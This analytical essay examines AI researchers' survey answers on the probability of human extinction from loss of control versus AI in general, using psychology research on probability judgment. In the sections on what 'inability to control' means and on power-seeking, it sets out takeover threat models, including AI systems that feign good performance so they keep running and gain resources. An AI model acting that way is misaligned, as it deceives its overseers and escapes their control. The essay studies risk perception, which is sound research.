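If the 2023 gap was not due to chance, some researchers gave extinction from loss of control a higher probability than they would have given extinction from AI in general. Psychologists have produced similar reversals in experiments since the 1970s, and their work suggests three possible explanations. Loss of control may make a more believable story than "AI advances". Naming it may remind people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. Or the wording may lead people to assume that control is lost and estimate only how likely extinction would then be. More than one explanation could be right, since respondents may have reasoned in different ways.

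### More detail can make an event seem more likely

AI Impacts offered only two explanations in 2022, noise and "the representativeness heuristic". The heuristic is the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a mental picture, such as a stereotype. Tversky and Kahneman reported the classic demonstrations in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983).

Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. Linda's description fits a feminist well and a bank teller badly, so adding feminism to the option makes it match her description better, even though it makes the option less probable.

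Those students saw both statements, whereas each ESPAI respondent saw only one of the two extinction questions. In a version closer to the survey's design, half of the participants ranked "bank teller" along with five other statements by probability, and the other half ranked "bank teller and feminist" along with the same five. Undergraduates gave "bank teller and feminist" an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. Doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory gave almost the same ranks, 3.1 and 4.3.

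Statistical training helped only when people could compare the two statements directly. When students rated both on a nine-point scale, 82% of untrained undergraduates rated the feminist bank teller as more likely than the bank teller, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. Machine learning researchers know the rules of probability well, but those who see only the question about loss of control can't compare it with the question about AI in general.

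Knowing the subject didn't prevent this error either. Tversky and Kahneman asked practising physicians to rank symptoms by likelihood in cases such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung. The physicians ranked partial paralysis, a very unusual symptom in such patients, as less likely than partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical one. Across five such cases, with separate groups ranking the combinations and the unusual symptoms alone, the average ranks were 2.8 and 4.3 respectively, where a lower number means more likely.

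In the experiments most like the ESPAI, people made forecasts. In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability of events in 1983. Some judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. A few months earlier, 245 students had done the same with other events. The table gives geometric means, which a few high answers affect less than they would an ordinary mean.

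| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete suspension of US-Soviet diplomatic relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

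Adding the invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate of a diplomatic break, although relations could have broken down for many other reasons. The other two increases were closer to 50%. In 2023, the ESPAI mean was about 20% higher for the control question, a modest gap by comparison, though ordinary and geometric means are not strictly comparable.

Representativeness also fits the lower answers to the hundred-year question. Tversky and Kahneman observe that an arbitrary restriction usually makes an event seem less likely, but a restriction that makes for a better story makes it seem more likely. "Within the next 100 years" adds a deadline without improving the story, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" adds a cause that readers will recognise from decades of fiction.

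The ESPAI did not measure how well loss of control fits researchers' idea of an AI disaster. For the Linda problem, a separate group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled each type of person, and these ranks had a correlation of 0.98 with the probability ranks. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results do not show how common such errors are in general.

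### Whether such answers are errors

Some psychologists deny that ranking the feminist bank teller higher is a mistake about probability. According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Gerd Gigerenzer argued in a 1996 exchange that many supposed biases can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies instead of probabilities. Ralph Hertwig and Gigerenzer also argued that participants do not understand words such as "probability" and "and" as the experimenters intend.

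Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that the format of the question strongly affects the answers. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second percentage cannot be higher than the first, but 65% of the students gave a higher figure for it. When they asked instead how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake.

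Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman ran experiments together to settle the dispute about wording, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They asked participants how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, or "bank tellers and feminists", and did the same with a man called James, whose description suggests an artist and not a Republican. According to *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), the results supported Kahneman in two of three experiments with Linda, but in only one of three with James.

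Chandrashekar and colleagues then repeated the test online with 1,032 people, in separate groups and with a plan registered in advance. Participants estimated that 18.8 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers and feminists, and that 9.9 were bank tellers. With the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists", the estimate was 19.6, so confusion over "and" does not explain the result. The effect did not appear for James. Participants estimated that 15.2 of 100 people like him were Republicans and artists, and that 18.4 were Republicans.

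The conjunction error is therefore real but depends on the story. It nearly doubles the estimate for Linda and vanishes for James, so we cannot assume that it affects estimates of AI extinction. The dispute over "and" hardly matters for the ESPAI, because its questions do not join two events with that word. However, they ask for a probability rather than a frequency, and in the health survey more people made the error when asked for a probability.

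*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, by Charness, Karni and Levin, reports that small payments for correct answers reduced the error significantly, and that letting people consult one or two others reduced it dramatically. AI Impacts paid researchers for taking part but could not reward accuracy, since nobody knows the right answer. The people in the experiment saw both statements, however, and payment and discussion may help much less when someone sees only one.

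Some respondents may also have misunderstood the general question. In an early study, most people said that a description was more likely to belong to a physical education teacher than to a teacher. Tversky and Kahneman concede that these people may have taken "teacher" to mean a classroom teacher, in which case their answers were consistent. Similarly, a respondent might take "future AI advances" to mean scientific progress that goes well by its own standards, and not count systems that escape control as an "advance". That respondent would answer the general question about a smaller set of disasters than AI Impacts had in mind.

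The forecasters who read about Poland may not have made a mistake. Someone who had not thought of an invasion learns from the question that one could plausibly lead to a diplomatic break, and can reasonably raise their estimate. If so, the other group made the mistake, giving too low a number because they overlooked that route.

### Naming a cause brings it to mind

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi considered the conjunction error as an explanation for the 2023 results, but also wondered whether mentioning loss of control had biased people or was instead "snapping them out of not thinking about what might happen at all".

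When people consider a broad category, they can fail to think of some of its members. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every word of the first kind is also of the second kind, but the median estimates were 13.4 for the "ing" words and 4.7 for the broader category, because words ending in "ing" are much easier to think of.

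Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned this observation into a general account in 1994, called support theory. It holds that people judge descriptions of events and not the events themselves. Each description *A* has some amount of support, *s(A)*, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind when a person reads it. The judged probability of *A* as opposed to an alternative *B* is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

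If extinction from AI has a support of 1 and survival has a support of 19, the judged probability of extinction is 1/20, or 5%. If a more vivid description raises the support for extinction to 2, the probability becomes 2/21, or 9.5%, although the person has learned no new facts about AI.

The theory's main claim is that splitting a broad description into parts, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, tends to increase its support. They asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Students who judged the parts separately gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

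These figures fit the idea that people overlook causes they are not reminded of. However, each part was well below 58%, even though the parts added up to more than the whole, while in the ESPAI a single part got a higher number than the whole. Support theory allows this because it requires only that the whole get no higher a number than the sum of its parts, but the effect of unpacking would have to outweigh all the other causes that the general question includes.

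Tversky and Kahneman found that naming a motive or cause tends to make an event seem more likely when it explains the event well, is fairly likely in itself and isn't obvious. In another of their experiments, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. They suspected that the oil result was smaller because a large drop in consumption already makes people think of higher prices.

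Later experiments found that unpacking does not always raise estimates. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman and colleagues reported that naming typical members of a category barely changed people's judgments, while naming unusual members lowered them. People who read "disease" apparently already think of common diseases, so listing those adds nothing, but listing rare diseases draws attention away from the common ones.

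These findings make the first two explanations hard to combine. Representativeness can raise the control answers only if loss of control is a typical picture of how AI ends humanity, but a reminder can raise them only if researchers don't already have loss of control in mind when they read "AI advances causing human extinction". The two explanations could hold for different people. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, so many others may have had no scenario in mind.

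A variant of the Linda problem suggests how to separate the two effects. Tversky and Kahneman had three groups rate one statement each on a scale from 1 to 9:

- "Linda is a bank teller": 3.3
- The same statement with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added: 3.9
- "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement": 4.5

The first two statements describe the same event, so the rise from 3.3 to 3.9 came from mentioning feminism without asserting it, and the rest of the rise came from asserting it. AI Impacts could run the same test by asking a third group about extinction from future AI advances, "whether or not humans lose control of them". If the answers matched those to the question about loss of control, mentioning loss of control would be enough to explain the gap.

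The existing data allow a weaker test. About half of the 2023 respondents had already rated the eleven worrying scenarios, which included a catastrophe caused by an AI's badly set goals. If the control question works as a reminder, it should have had less effect on them. In the extreme case, the gap would be zero in that half and about 6.4 points in the other, for an average of 3.2. The difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the public data could be used to detect a difference of 6.4 points, but not one half as large. An analyst would also have to allow for another reminder, because some respondents had read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

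In the same survey, reminders may have had the opposite effect. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the same chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. The two events are nearly the same. But before the question about all occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of hard cases may have led them to give a later date. Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, and the questions differed in other ways, but the 69-year difference suggests that such reminders could influence these respondents.

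### Taking the loss of control as given

The control question asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" extinction. A respondent might assume that humans will be unable to control advanced AI and estimate only how likely extinction would be in that case, just as someone who hears about the chance of "the dam's weakness causing a flood" may assume that the dam is weak and think only about the flood. This is less of a problem for the general question, because hardly anyone doubts that there will be future AI advances.

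The difference can be large. For a consistent respondent,

P(extinction from loss of control) = P(loss of control) × P(extinction if control is lost).

Suppose a researcher sees a 20% chance that humans will lose control and a 30% chance of extinction if they do. The right answer to the control question is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the researcher also sees a 2% chance of extinction from AI in other ways, the right answer to the general question is 8%. But if the researcher takes the loss of control as given, their answer to the control question will be 30%.

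Only a minority would have to read the question conditionally to produce the 2023 gap. If those readers gave 40% on average, and everyone else in the group had the same 16.2% mean as the people asked the general question, conditional readers would have to make up about 13% of the group to bring the overall mean to 19.4%. That share would be about 20% if respondents thought that other causes added two points to the total risk.

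A minority of that size would also fit the small difference between the shares of people answering 10% or more. About half of the 13% would probably have answered below 10% on the intended reading. If all of them moved to 10% or more, the share would rise by about 7 points, compared with the 4.4 points observed. A few people giving much higher numbers would also explain the wider spread of the control answers, which had a standard deviation of 26 points against 23. The hundred-year question adds a date rather than a doubtful cause, so respondents had nothing comparable to take for granted, and their answers were not higher.

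Tversky and Kahneman thought that conditional judgments lay behind some of their own results. They argued that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than to judge how likely both are together. But they doubted that people were simply answering the conditional question instead. In the health survey, those who made the error said on average that 45% of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A new group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had one, said 59%. If the first group had been answering the conditional question, the two figures should have been about the same. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the conditional figure and do not adjust it enough. The researcher in the example might start at 30%, remember that control may never be lost, and settle on 15%, nearly double the 8% for AI in general.

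Nobody has tested this explanation on the ESPAI questions, though it would be easy to do. In the health survey, asking students first what percentage of the men were over 55 cut the share who made the error from 65% to 31%. AI Impacts could ask one group how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI before asking how likely that is to cause extinction. If this group gave lower probabilities of extinction than people asked only the second question, that would suggest that some people had been answering it without estimating the chance of losing control. AI Impacts already has volunteers think aloud as they take its draft surveys, which could show more directly how people understand the question.

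### A broader outcome with a lower number

The 2023 survey showed another, larger reversal. The mean probability was 9% for an "extremely bad" outcome on the overall-impact question, but 16.2% on the general question. thezvi called the survey's figures for disaster "a direct contradiction".

Supposing that HLMI will exist does not remove the contradiction. Suppose respondents think that HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing. If the risk of extinction is at most 9% when it does, futures with HLMI contribute at most 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 points to the general answer. At least 9 more points would have to come from the 20% of futures without HLMI, so AI in those futures would need at least a 45% chance of ending or disempowering humanity. Respondents would then have to think weaker AI at least five times as dangerous as HLMI, which would be strange.

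The answers could be consistent if respondents did not regard all disempowerment as extremely bad. The general question mentions disempowerment, but the overall-impact question gives extinction as its only example of an extremely bad outcome. A researcher who imagines AI systems running the world while people live comfortably might count that as disempowerment in one question and as "on balance bad" in the other. Respondents gave "on balance bad" an average probability of 18%, and the gap would close if about two-fifths of that came from such scenarios. Mentioning disempowerment may also have reminded people of outcomes they had overlooked, as support theory would predict.

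The format probably matters too, since the five probabilities had to add up to 100%. When people judge outcomes one at a time, the total often exceeds 100%. In Tversky and Koehler's study of causes of death, the separate estimates for all natural and unnatural causes added up to 126%. Scaling those down to 100% would cut each by about a fifth. The same cut would lower the general question's mean from 16.2% to about 13%, which is nearly half of the gap.

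People also tend to favour an even split among the options they are given, which Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) call partition dependence. With five options, an even split is 20% each. A question about a single event has in effect two options, it happens or it doesn't, so an even split is 50%. Suppose a person's real estimate is 5.5%, but their answer moves a quarter of the way towards the even split. They would answer about 9% when dividing 100% among five outcomes and nearly 17% when asked about one, close to the two means in the survey.

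This match proves little, since two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two means. The explanation also can't apply to everyone, because AI Impacts reports that a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave 0% to an extremely bad outcome, and anyone drifting towards 20% would have answered above 0%. The median was 5% for both questions, so any drift must have been concentrated among people with higher answers.

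The 2022 survey is a bigger problem for explanations based on format. It had the same five options, but the two means, 14% and 15.7%, were only 1.7 points apart. Just 149 people answered the general question that year, so the true gap could have been as large as about 5.7 points if answers to the two questions varied about as widely. That is still less than the 7.2-point gap in 2023. The format may explain why the overall-impact question tends to draw lower numbers, but something else probably widened the gap in 2023.

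The comparison is also weak evidence against the conditional reading. The overall-impact question explicitly asks respondents to assume a dangerous technology, yet its mean answer was the lowest of the four. If such an assumption raises answers, other features of the question more than offset the effect.

### Whether 5% means 5%

All of these comparisons assume that a respondent who writes 5% means something close to one in twenty. Karger and colleagues cast doubt on this in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), where they asked college graduates to estimate the risk of extinction from AI in two ways. According to AI Impacts, one group first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the two sets of answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. A drop of that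 size would turn 5% into about one in 20 million.

Respondents saw the examples and the "1 in X" format together, so either could have caused the drop. Examples of rare events suggest that tiny numbers are reasonable answers. A blank followed by a percent sign suggests a whole number between 0 and 100, and most people do not think to write 0.00001.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents who answered 5% meant something as small as 0.0001%. A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. If 5% meant almost nothing, it would also be unclear what 10% or 50% meant, and it would be odd if many people's real estimates were above 10% but hardly any were near 5%. AI Impacts adds that only one study has found the effect, and that nobody knows which of the two sets of answers is more reliable.

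These replies count strongly against the idea that people round tiny estimates up to 5%, but less strongly against the idea that many people have no particular number in mind. Such a person may believe only that the risk is small but worth taking seriously, and choose an answer that expresses this on whatever scale is available. The answer might be 5% on a percentage scale and one in a million after reading about lightning, without either being a rounded version of the other.

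It also argues that if seeing examples of low-probability events lowers people's estimates, those who have thought a lot about the impacts of advanced AI should give much lower numbers, because they have probably come across such examples. Their median for extinction was higher, though that could be because worried people think about AI more, which would hide any drop from seeing the examples. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but they expect researchers with quantitative training to be less susceptible than the public.

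The example-odds effect cannot explain the gap between the general and control questions, because both asked for a plain probability and gave no examples. It does affect how to interpret the size of the gap. The second answer is twice the first if 5% and 10% are measured probabilities, but if respondents use them as neighbouring figures for "small but serious", a slight increase in worry is enough to move them from one to the other. A more vivid description could easily cause that increase.

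## What the answers say about misuse and other causes

The median estimate was 5 points higher for extinction from loss of control than for extinction from AI in general, and the mean was 3.2 points higher in 2023 and 4.8 in 2022. Subtracting the loss-of-control estimate from the general one should leave the risk from other causes, such as misuse and war, but here it gives a negative number.

The answers don't support subtracting the estimate for loss of control from the estimate for AI in general, so they don't show that the remainder is zero or that researchers fear only loss of control.

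### Why subtraction fails

Subtracting the median estimate for loss of control from the median for AI in general doesn't reliably give the median for other causes, even when each researcher's answers are consistent. Suppose three researchers each split the total risk into loss of control and other causes, with no overlap.

| | Loss of control | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 0% | 5% | 5% |
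| Researcher B | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Researcher C | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Median | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Mean | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Subtracting the medians gives 5 − 4 = 1% for other causes, but the median for other causes is 4%. Subtraction can also give too high a figure. If the three people had answered 0%, 0% and 10% for loss of control, and 0%, 10% and 0% for other causes, both medians would be 0%. Their totals would be 0%, 10% and 10%, with a median of 10%, so subtraction would give 10% for other causes instead of 0%. These errors occur because the person with the median total may not have given the median answer for either part.

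Means do add up, as the bottom row shows. The random groups represent the whole research community, so subtracting one ESPAI mean from the other would be valid if people answered both questions consistently. But the 2023 remainder is so far below zero that chance is an unlikely explanation. The subtraction fails because the answers are inconsistent, perhaps because a vivid cause can lead people to misjudge probabilities.

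Suppose that naming loss of control raised the average answer by *b* points above what respondents really believed. The average risk from other causes would then be *b* − 3.2 points. That is zero if *b* is 3.2, and 4.8 points, or about 30% of the total, if *b* is 8. The surveys did not measure *b*, so a small risk from other causes fits the data as well as a large one. If people who saw the general question forgot about some dangers, the total of 16.2% is too low, and the risk from other causes would be larger.

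Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. For example, a terrorist group might release an AI system that then escapes the group's control. If a researcher gives loss of control 6% and misuse 4%, with 2% in both, the total is 6 + 4 − 2 = 8%. Subtracting loss of control from that total leaves 2%, which is half the researcher's estimate for misuse.

### What "inability to control" might include

The size of the remainder also depends on what respondents counted as loss of control, which the control question leaves open. "Human inability" could refer to a system's operators or to humanity as a whole, and "control" could mean the technical ability to direct and stop a machine or the political ability to govern a technology. The table uses a narrow reading, in which people can't direct, correct or stop the systems themselves, and a broad one, in which society fails to keep AI in check.

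| Scenario | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Included | Included |
| Accident | Only if nobody could stop the system in time | Included |
| Weapons made with AI | Excluded | Arguable |
| Failure to regulate | Excluded, unless systems then escape control | Included |
| Gradual loss of influence | Arguable | Included |
| A small group of people seizing power | Excluded | Arguable |

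AI takeover is the clear case of loss of control. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes two forms. In one, a few superintelligent systems use far-future technology to pursue goals that nobody has tested. In the other, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed, training favours systems that appear good at the goal people set. A system with a different goal, such as gaining power, has a reason to appear good at the one people set, because they will then keep it running and put it in charge of important resources.

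Accidents are harder to classify. If a defence system launches missiles before anyone can intervene, humans were unable to control it. If software wrongly reports an incoming attack, and officers believe the report and fire back, they could still have switched the software off.

People who use AI to design a weapon, such as a virus, may have full control of the system. Only a respondent who thinks of humanity as a single actor, unable to keep AI away from dangerous people, would count this as an inability to control AI. Failure to regulate is similarly unclear, because governments that can't stop companies from racing each other have lost control of an industry, while the question is about control of "future advanced AI systems". Still, a race could lead someone to build a system that nobody can stop, so a respondent who worries mainly about politics might give a high probability on the control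 question.

Gradual loss of influence is ambiguous in another way. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI one at a time, because it makes them better and more cheaply, until people have no real say and can't reverse the process. This could happen without any system disobeying anyone. The word "inability" fits the outcome well, but not the many voluntary steps that lead to it.

If a few people use AI to seize power, they still control the AI, so the cause falls outside the narrow reading of the control question, though it is plainly an effect of AI advances. It is less clear whether the outcome belongs in the general question, which is worded as "disempowerment of the human species". Taken literally, the species has kept its power, since some of its members rule the world, but nearly all of its billions of members would have lost any say in their future. The answer also depends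 on whether the takeover is permanent. Dictatorships have often ended when the ruler died or the army changed sides, and a regime with AI soldiers might not have those weaknesses.

AI Impacts had in mind the effective end of humanity. Rule by a few humans is further from that than rule by machines is, but respondents could reasonably include it in their estimates. A respondent who left it out could consistently give low answers to both questions while believing that such a regime was the most likely AI disaster.

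Even careful writers sometimes misstate which outcome a figure covers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean permanent disempowerment. But it presents the 14.4% mean from the hundred-year question as a figure for extinction, though the question also covered disempowerment.

At least one participant, machine learning researcher Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey dwelt on extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He also found it unclear what the imagined AI could do and when it would exist. Leaving the mechanism out of the general question is defensible, because the aim is a total and any list of mechanisms would omit some possibilities. The objection is stronger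 when someone uses the answers to compare causes, because even the control question specifies only that humans fail to control AI, not how that would kill or disempower anyone.

Respondents who read "control" broadly would count some disasters from "other causes" as loss of control. On the broadest reading, every AI disaster is a failure of control, and a consistent respondent would give both questions the same number. This could explain why the answers seem to leave little or no probability for other causes. It can't explain why the control answers were higher, unless respondents also read "AI advances" too narrowly. A broad reading also changes what the 10% means, since some of those who gave it may have been thinking of weak governments or terrorists instead of AI systems that don't obey people.

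### Concern about misuse and about wrong goals

The 2023 survey has more direct evidence about misuse. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents whether each of eleven scenarios deserved no, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. Unlike answers to the extinction questions, these ratings can be compared within one group of people.

| Scenario | Share answering "substantial" or "extreme" |
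|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens inequality by benefiting certain people disproportionately | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
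| A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Over 30%, at most 71% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions | Over 30%, at most 71% |

The other three scenarios were bias in AI making injustice worse, people spending less time with each other, and people struggling to find meaning once machines do nearly all the work.

The article's text doesn't give exact percentages for the two wrong-goals scenarios. It does say that every scenario drew substantial or extreme concern from more than 30% of respondents, and that the top five each drew it from at least 71%. According to the abstract of Grace and colleagues' preprint, six scenarios passed 50%. Those six include the five at the top of the table, so at least one of the two wrong-goals scenarios was at 50% or less, which is at least 23 points below the two misuse scenarios at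 73%. With 1,345 respondents, the standard error of each share is between 1 and 1.5 points, so chance can't account for a difference of that size.

The article's chart lists the scenarios from most to least extreme concern. A catastrophe from badly set AI goals is seventh, and humans losing their role in decisions is tenth. Ranking by combined shares would give a slightly different order, since inequality comes before dangerous groups in the chart despite its lower total. By either measure, these researchers considered misuse more concerning than AI with the wrong goals.

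Researchers' greater concern about misuse doesn't mean they considered it more likely to end humanity. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may be concerning because it would be especially disastrous, because it is especially likely, or both, and that their results can't separate these reasons. Suppose a researcher sees a 60% chance that some group will use AI to make a dangerous virus, and a 0.1% chance that such a virus would end humanity. The risk of extinction by this route is 0.06%. If the same researcher sees a 2% chance of a catastrophe from AI with badly set goals, and a 50% chance that it would end humanity, the risk by that route is 1%, about seventeen times as high. The researcher could still sensibly rate the virus as the greater concern, because people will probably have to deal with it.

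Deepfakes received the highest rating, though hardly anyone would expect them to end humanity, so respondents must have given a lot of weight to likelihood or to harm already visible in 2023. Severe wording may also have lowered some ratings. Grace and colleagues compare the 47% for economic powerlessness with a poll of American voters in which 68% considered "mass unemployment" an important concern, and suggest that people may find the more extreme outcome less likely. The public and AI researchers may differ for other reasons, but if severe wording does have this effect, it would also lower the rating for a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI.

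The thirty-year limit also matters because it ends in 2053, only six years after the date by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving in the combined forecast. Someone who expects loss of control to become a danger only once machines outperform people at everything could give it a modest rating for that period and a high probability over all time. Dangerous groups could use much weaker systems, so the limit excludes less of the risk from misuse.

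The ratings could also help show how respondents interpreted "inability to control". About half of those who answered the control question, or roughly 330 people, presumably rated the scenarios first. If their probabilities rose with their concern about wrong goals but not about dangerous groups, most probably read the question narrowly. If the probabilities rose equally with both, a broad reading would be more plausible, although a generally anxious person would give high answers to everything. The public data would be enough to check this.

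### Whether future systems will seek power

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about eleven traits that bear on the danger from AI. Between 649 and 667 people judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems in 2043 would have each trait. Most seemed to expect systems to be hard to predict. Grace and colleagues report that 82.3% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69.1% thought it likely or very likely that some would frequently behave in ways that surprise people. In a separate question, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

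Respondents considered "take actions to attain power" the least likely trait, and it was the only one with a median below "even chance". At least half therefore put its probability below 40%. Grace and colleagues call it "arguably the most sinister" of the traits because of its role in a well-known argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He argues that power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system whose goals conflict with ours would have a reason to take power from us.

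This result is evidence against the idea that most researchers expected machines to try to take over, at least within twenty years, but it is consistent with a 10% estimate for extinction from loss of control. A researcher could think that power-seeking systems have a 30% chance of existing by 2043 and, if they exist, a one-in-three chance of permanently defeating humanity, which already gives 10%. More danger could come after 2043. People could also lose control of a system that never seeks power, for instance one that pursues a badly chosen goal in an unforeseen way and can't be stopped in time.

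### Answers to Russell's argument

AI Impacts gave some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument about how an AI system could go wrong without anyone misusing it. His first premise is that the goal people give a system may not match human values, which are very hard to specify. His second is that a capable enough system will try to stay in existence and gain resources, because both help it complete its task.

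The argument also has a mathematical part. If a system's decisions affect *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, the system will often push the rest to extreme values, because nothing in the objective counts against doing so. For example, a system might run a region's farms to grow as much food as possible at the lowest cost. Its decisions also affect the water level of the local river, which is not part of its objective. If each extra litre adds even slightly to the harvest, the system will keep taking water until the river is dry.

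AI Impacts reports three sets of answers, each from about 1,300 people in 2023:

| Question about Russell's problem | More than average | Middle answer | Less than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How important is it? | 54% very important or among the most important in the field | 32% moderately important | 14% unimportant or not real |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | 57% harder | 30% as hard | 13% easier |
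| How valuable is it to work on today, compared with other problems in AI? | 31% more valuable | 39% as valuable | 30% less valuable |

Most respondents took the problem seriously, and only 5% said it wasn't real. But they were evenly divided on whether it deserved more or less work than other problems. A respondent could consider it important but too distant or too hard to work on productively now. On another question, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority than it had. That question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI. This can include protection against misuse, so the 70% weren't specifically supporting work on loss of control.

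Agreeing that Russell's argument "points at an important problem" is compatible with giving power-seeking a low rating, even though the argument claims that capable systems will gather resources. A respondent may be convinced by the part about badly specified goals but doubt that machines will try to preserve themselves, or may accept the whole argument but expect such systems only after 2043. The importance ratings also don't measure how the problem compares with misuse or how likely it is to cause extinction.

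### Whether researchers see loss of control as the main danger

The extinction answers are the best evidence that respondents attribute at least half of the extinction risk from AI to loss of control. The mean answer was 16.2% for AI in general and 19.4% for loss of control. For loss of control to make up less than half of the general figure, respondents' true average estimate for it would have to be below 8.1%, so the question's wording would have had to raise their answers to about 2.4 times what they believed. If the increase came from people who assumed that loss of control would happen and answered 40% on average, they would have to make up about 35% of respondents.

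Distortion on that scale is possible, though only one of the three forecasting examples from Tversky and Kahneman exceeded it. Less distortion would be enough to put loss of control below half of the total if people who saw the general question had overlooked misuse and war. For instance, if the true total were 24%, the 19.4% for loss of control would need to be just over 1.6 times its true value. But people may instead have overlooked loss of control until the control question reminded them of it. In that case, 19.4% would be the more reliable figure, and the true total would be at least that high.

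The case against rests mainly on the concern ratings, with some support from the low rating for power-seeking and the divided views on the value of working on Russell's problem. These answers are evidence that loss of control didn't dominate researchers' worries about AI. They are weak evidence about extinction, because the concern ratings cover every kind of harm within thirty years and the power-seeking rating covers only one route to losing control. A researcher can worry more about engineered viruses this decade and still think uncontrollable AI is more likely to cause human extinction.

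Many respondents may have had no settled view of how much of the danger comes from each cause. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many highly skilled machine learning researchers had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe. Researchers who have never considered how people might lose control of an AI system may form an opinion on the spot when asked for a probability. Deepfakes and engineered viruses need less explanation, which would tend to raise their concern ratings.

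Loss of control was probably a large part of what these researchers had in mind when they thought about extinction from AI. It is much less certain that it was the largest part, because AI Impacts never asked for the probability of extinction from misuse. A version of the question about "people deliberately using AI to do harm" would give a fairer comparison with loss of control than the general question does. Both versions would name a specific cause, so any tendency to overrate a named danger would affect both, though perhaps not equally.

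## Other surveys that separate the causes of AI catastrophe

Other surveys have asked about loss of control, misuse and other causes in ways that avoid some of the ESPAI's problems. The surveys that come closest to dividing the risk properly were limited to small groups of specialists, while those with larger samples asked about something other than extinction. None of them shows how AI researchers in general divide the risk, but they count against reading the ESPAI answers as a sign that misuse and war hardly matter to researchers.

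### What a sound division needs

To learn how someone divides the risk of an AI catastrophe among causes, a survey has to ask that person for the total probability and then for each cause's share. The definitions of the causes can't overlap, and there must be a category for everything else, or the parts won't add up to the total. Respondents also need a rule for classifying catastrophes that involve both misuse and loss of control.

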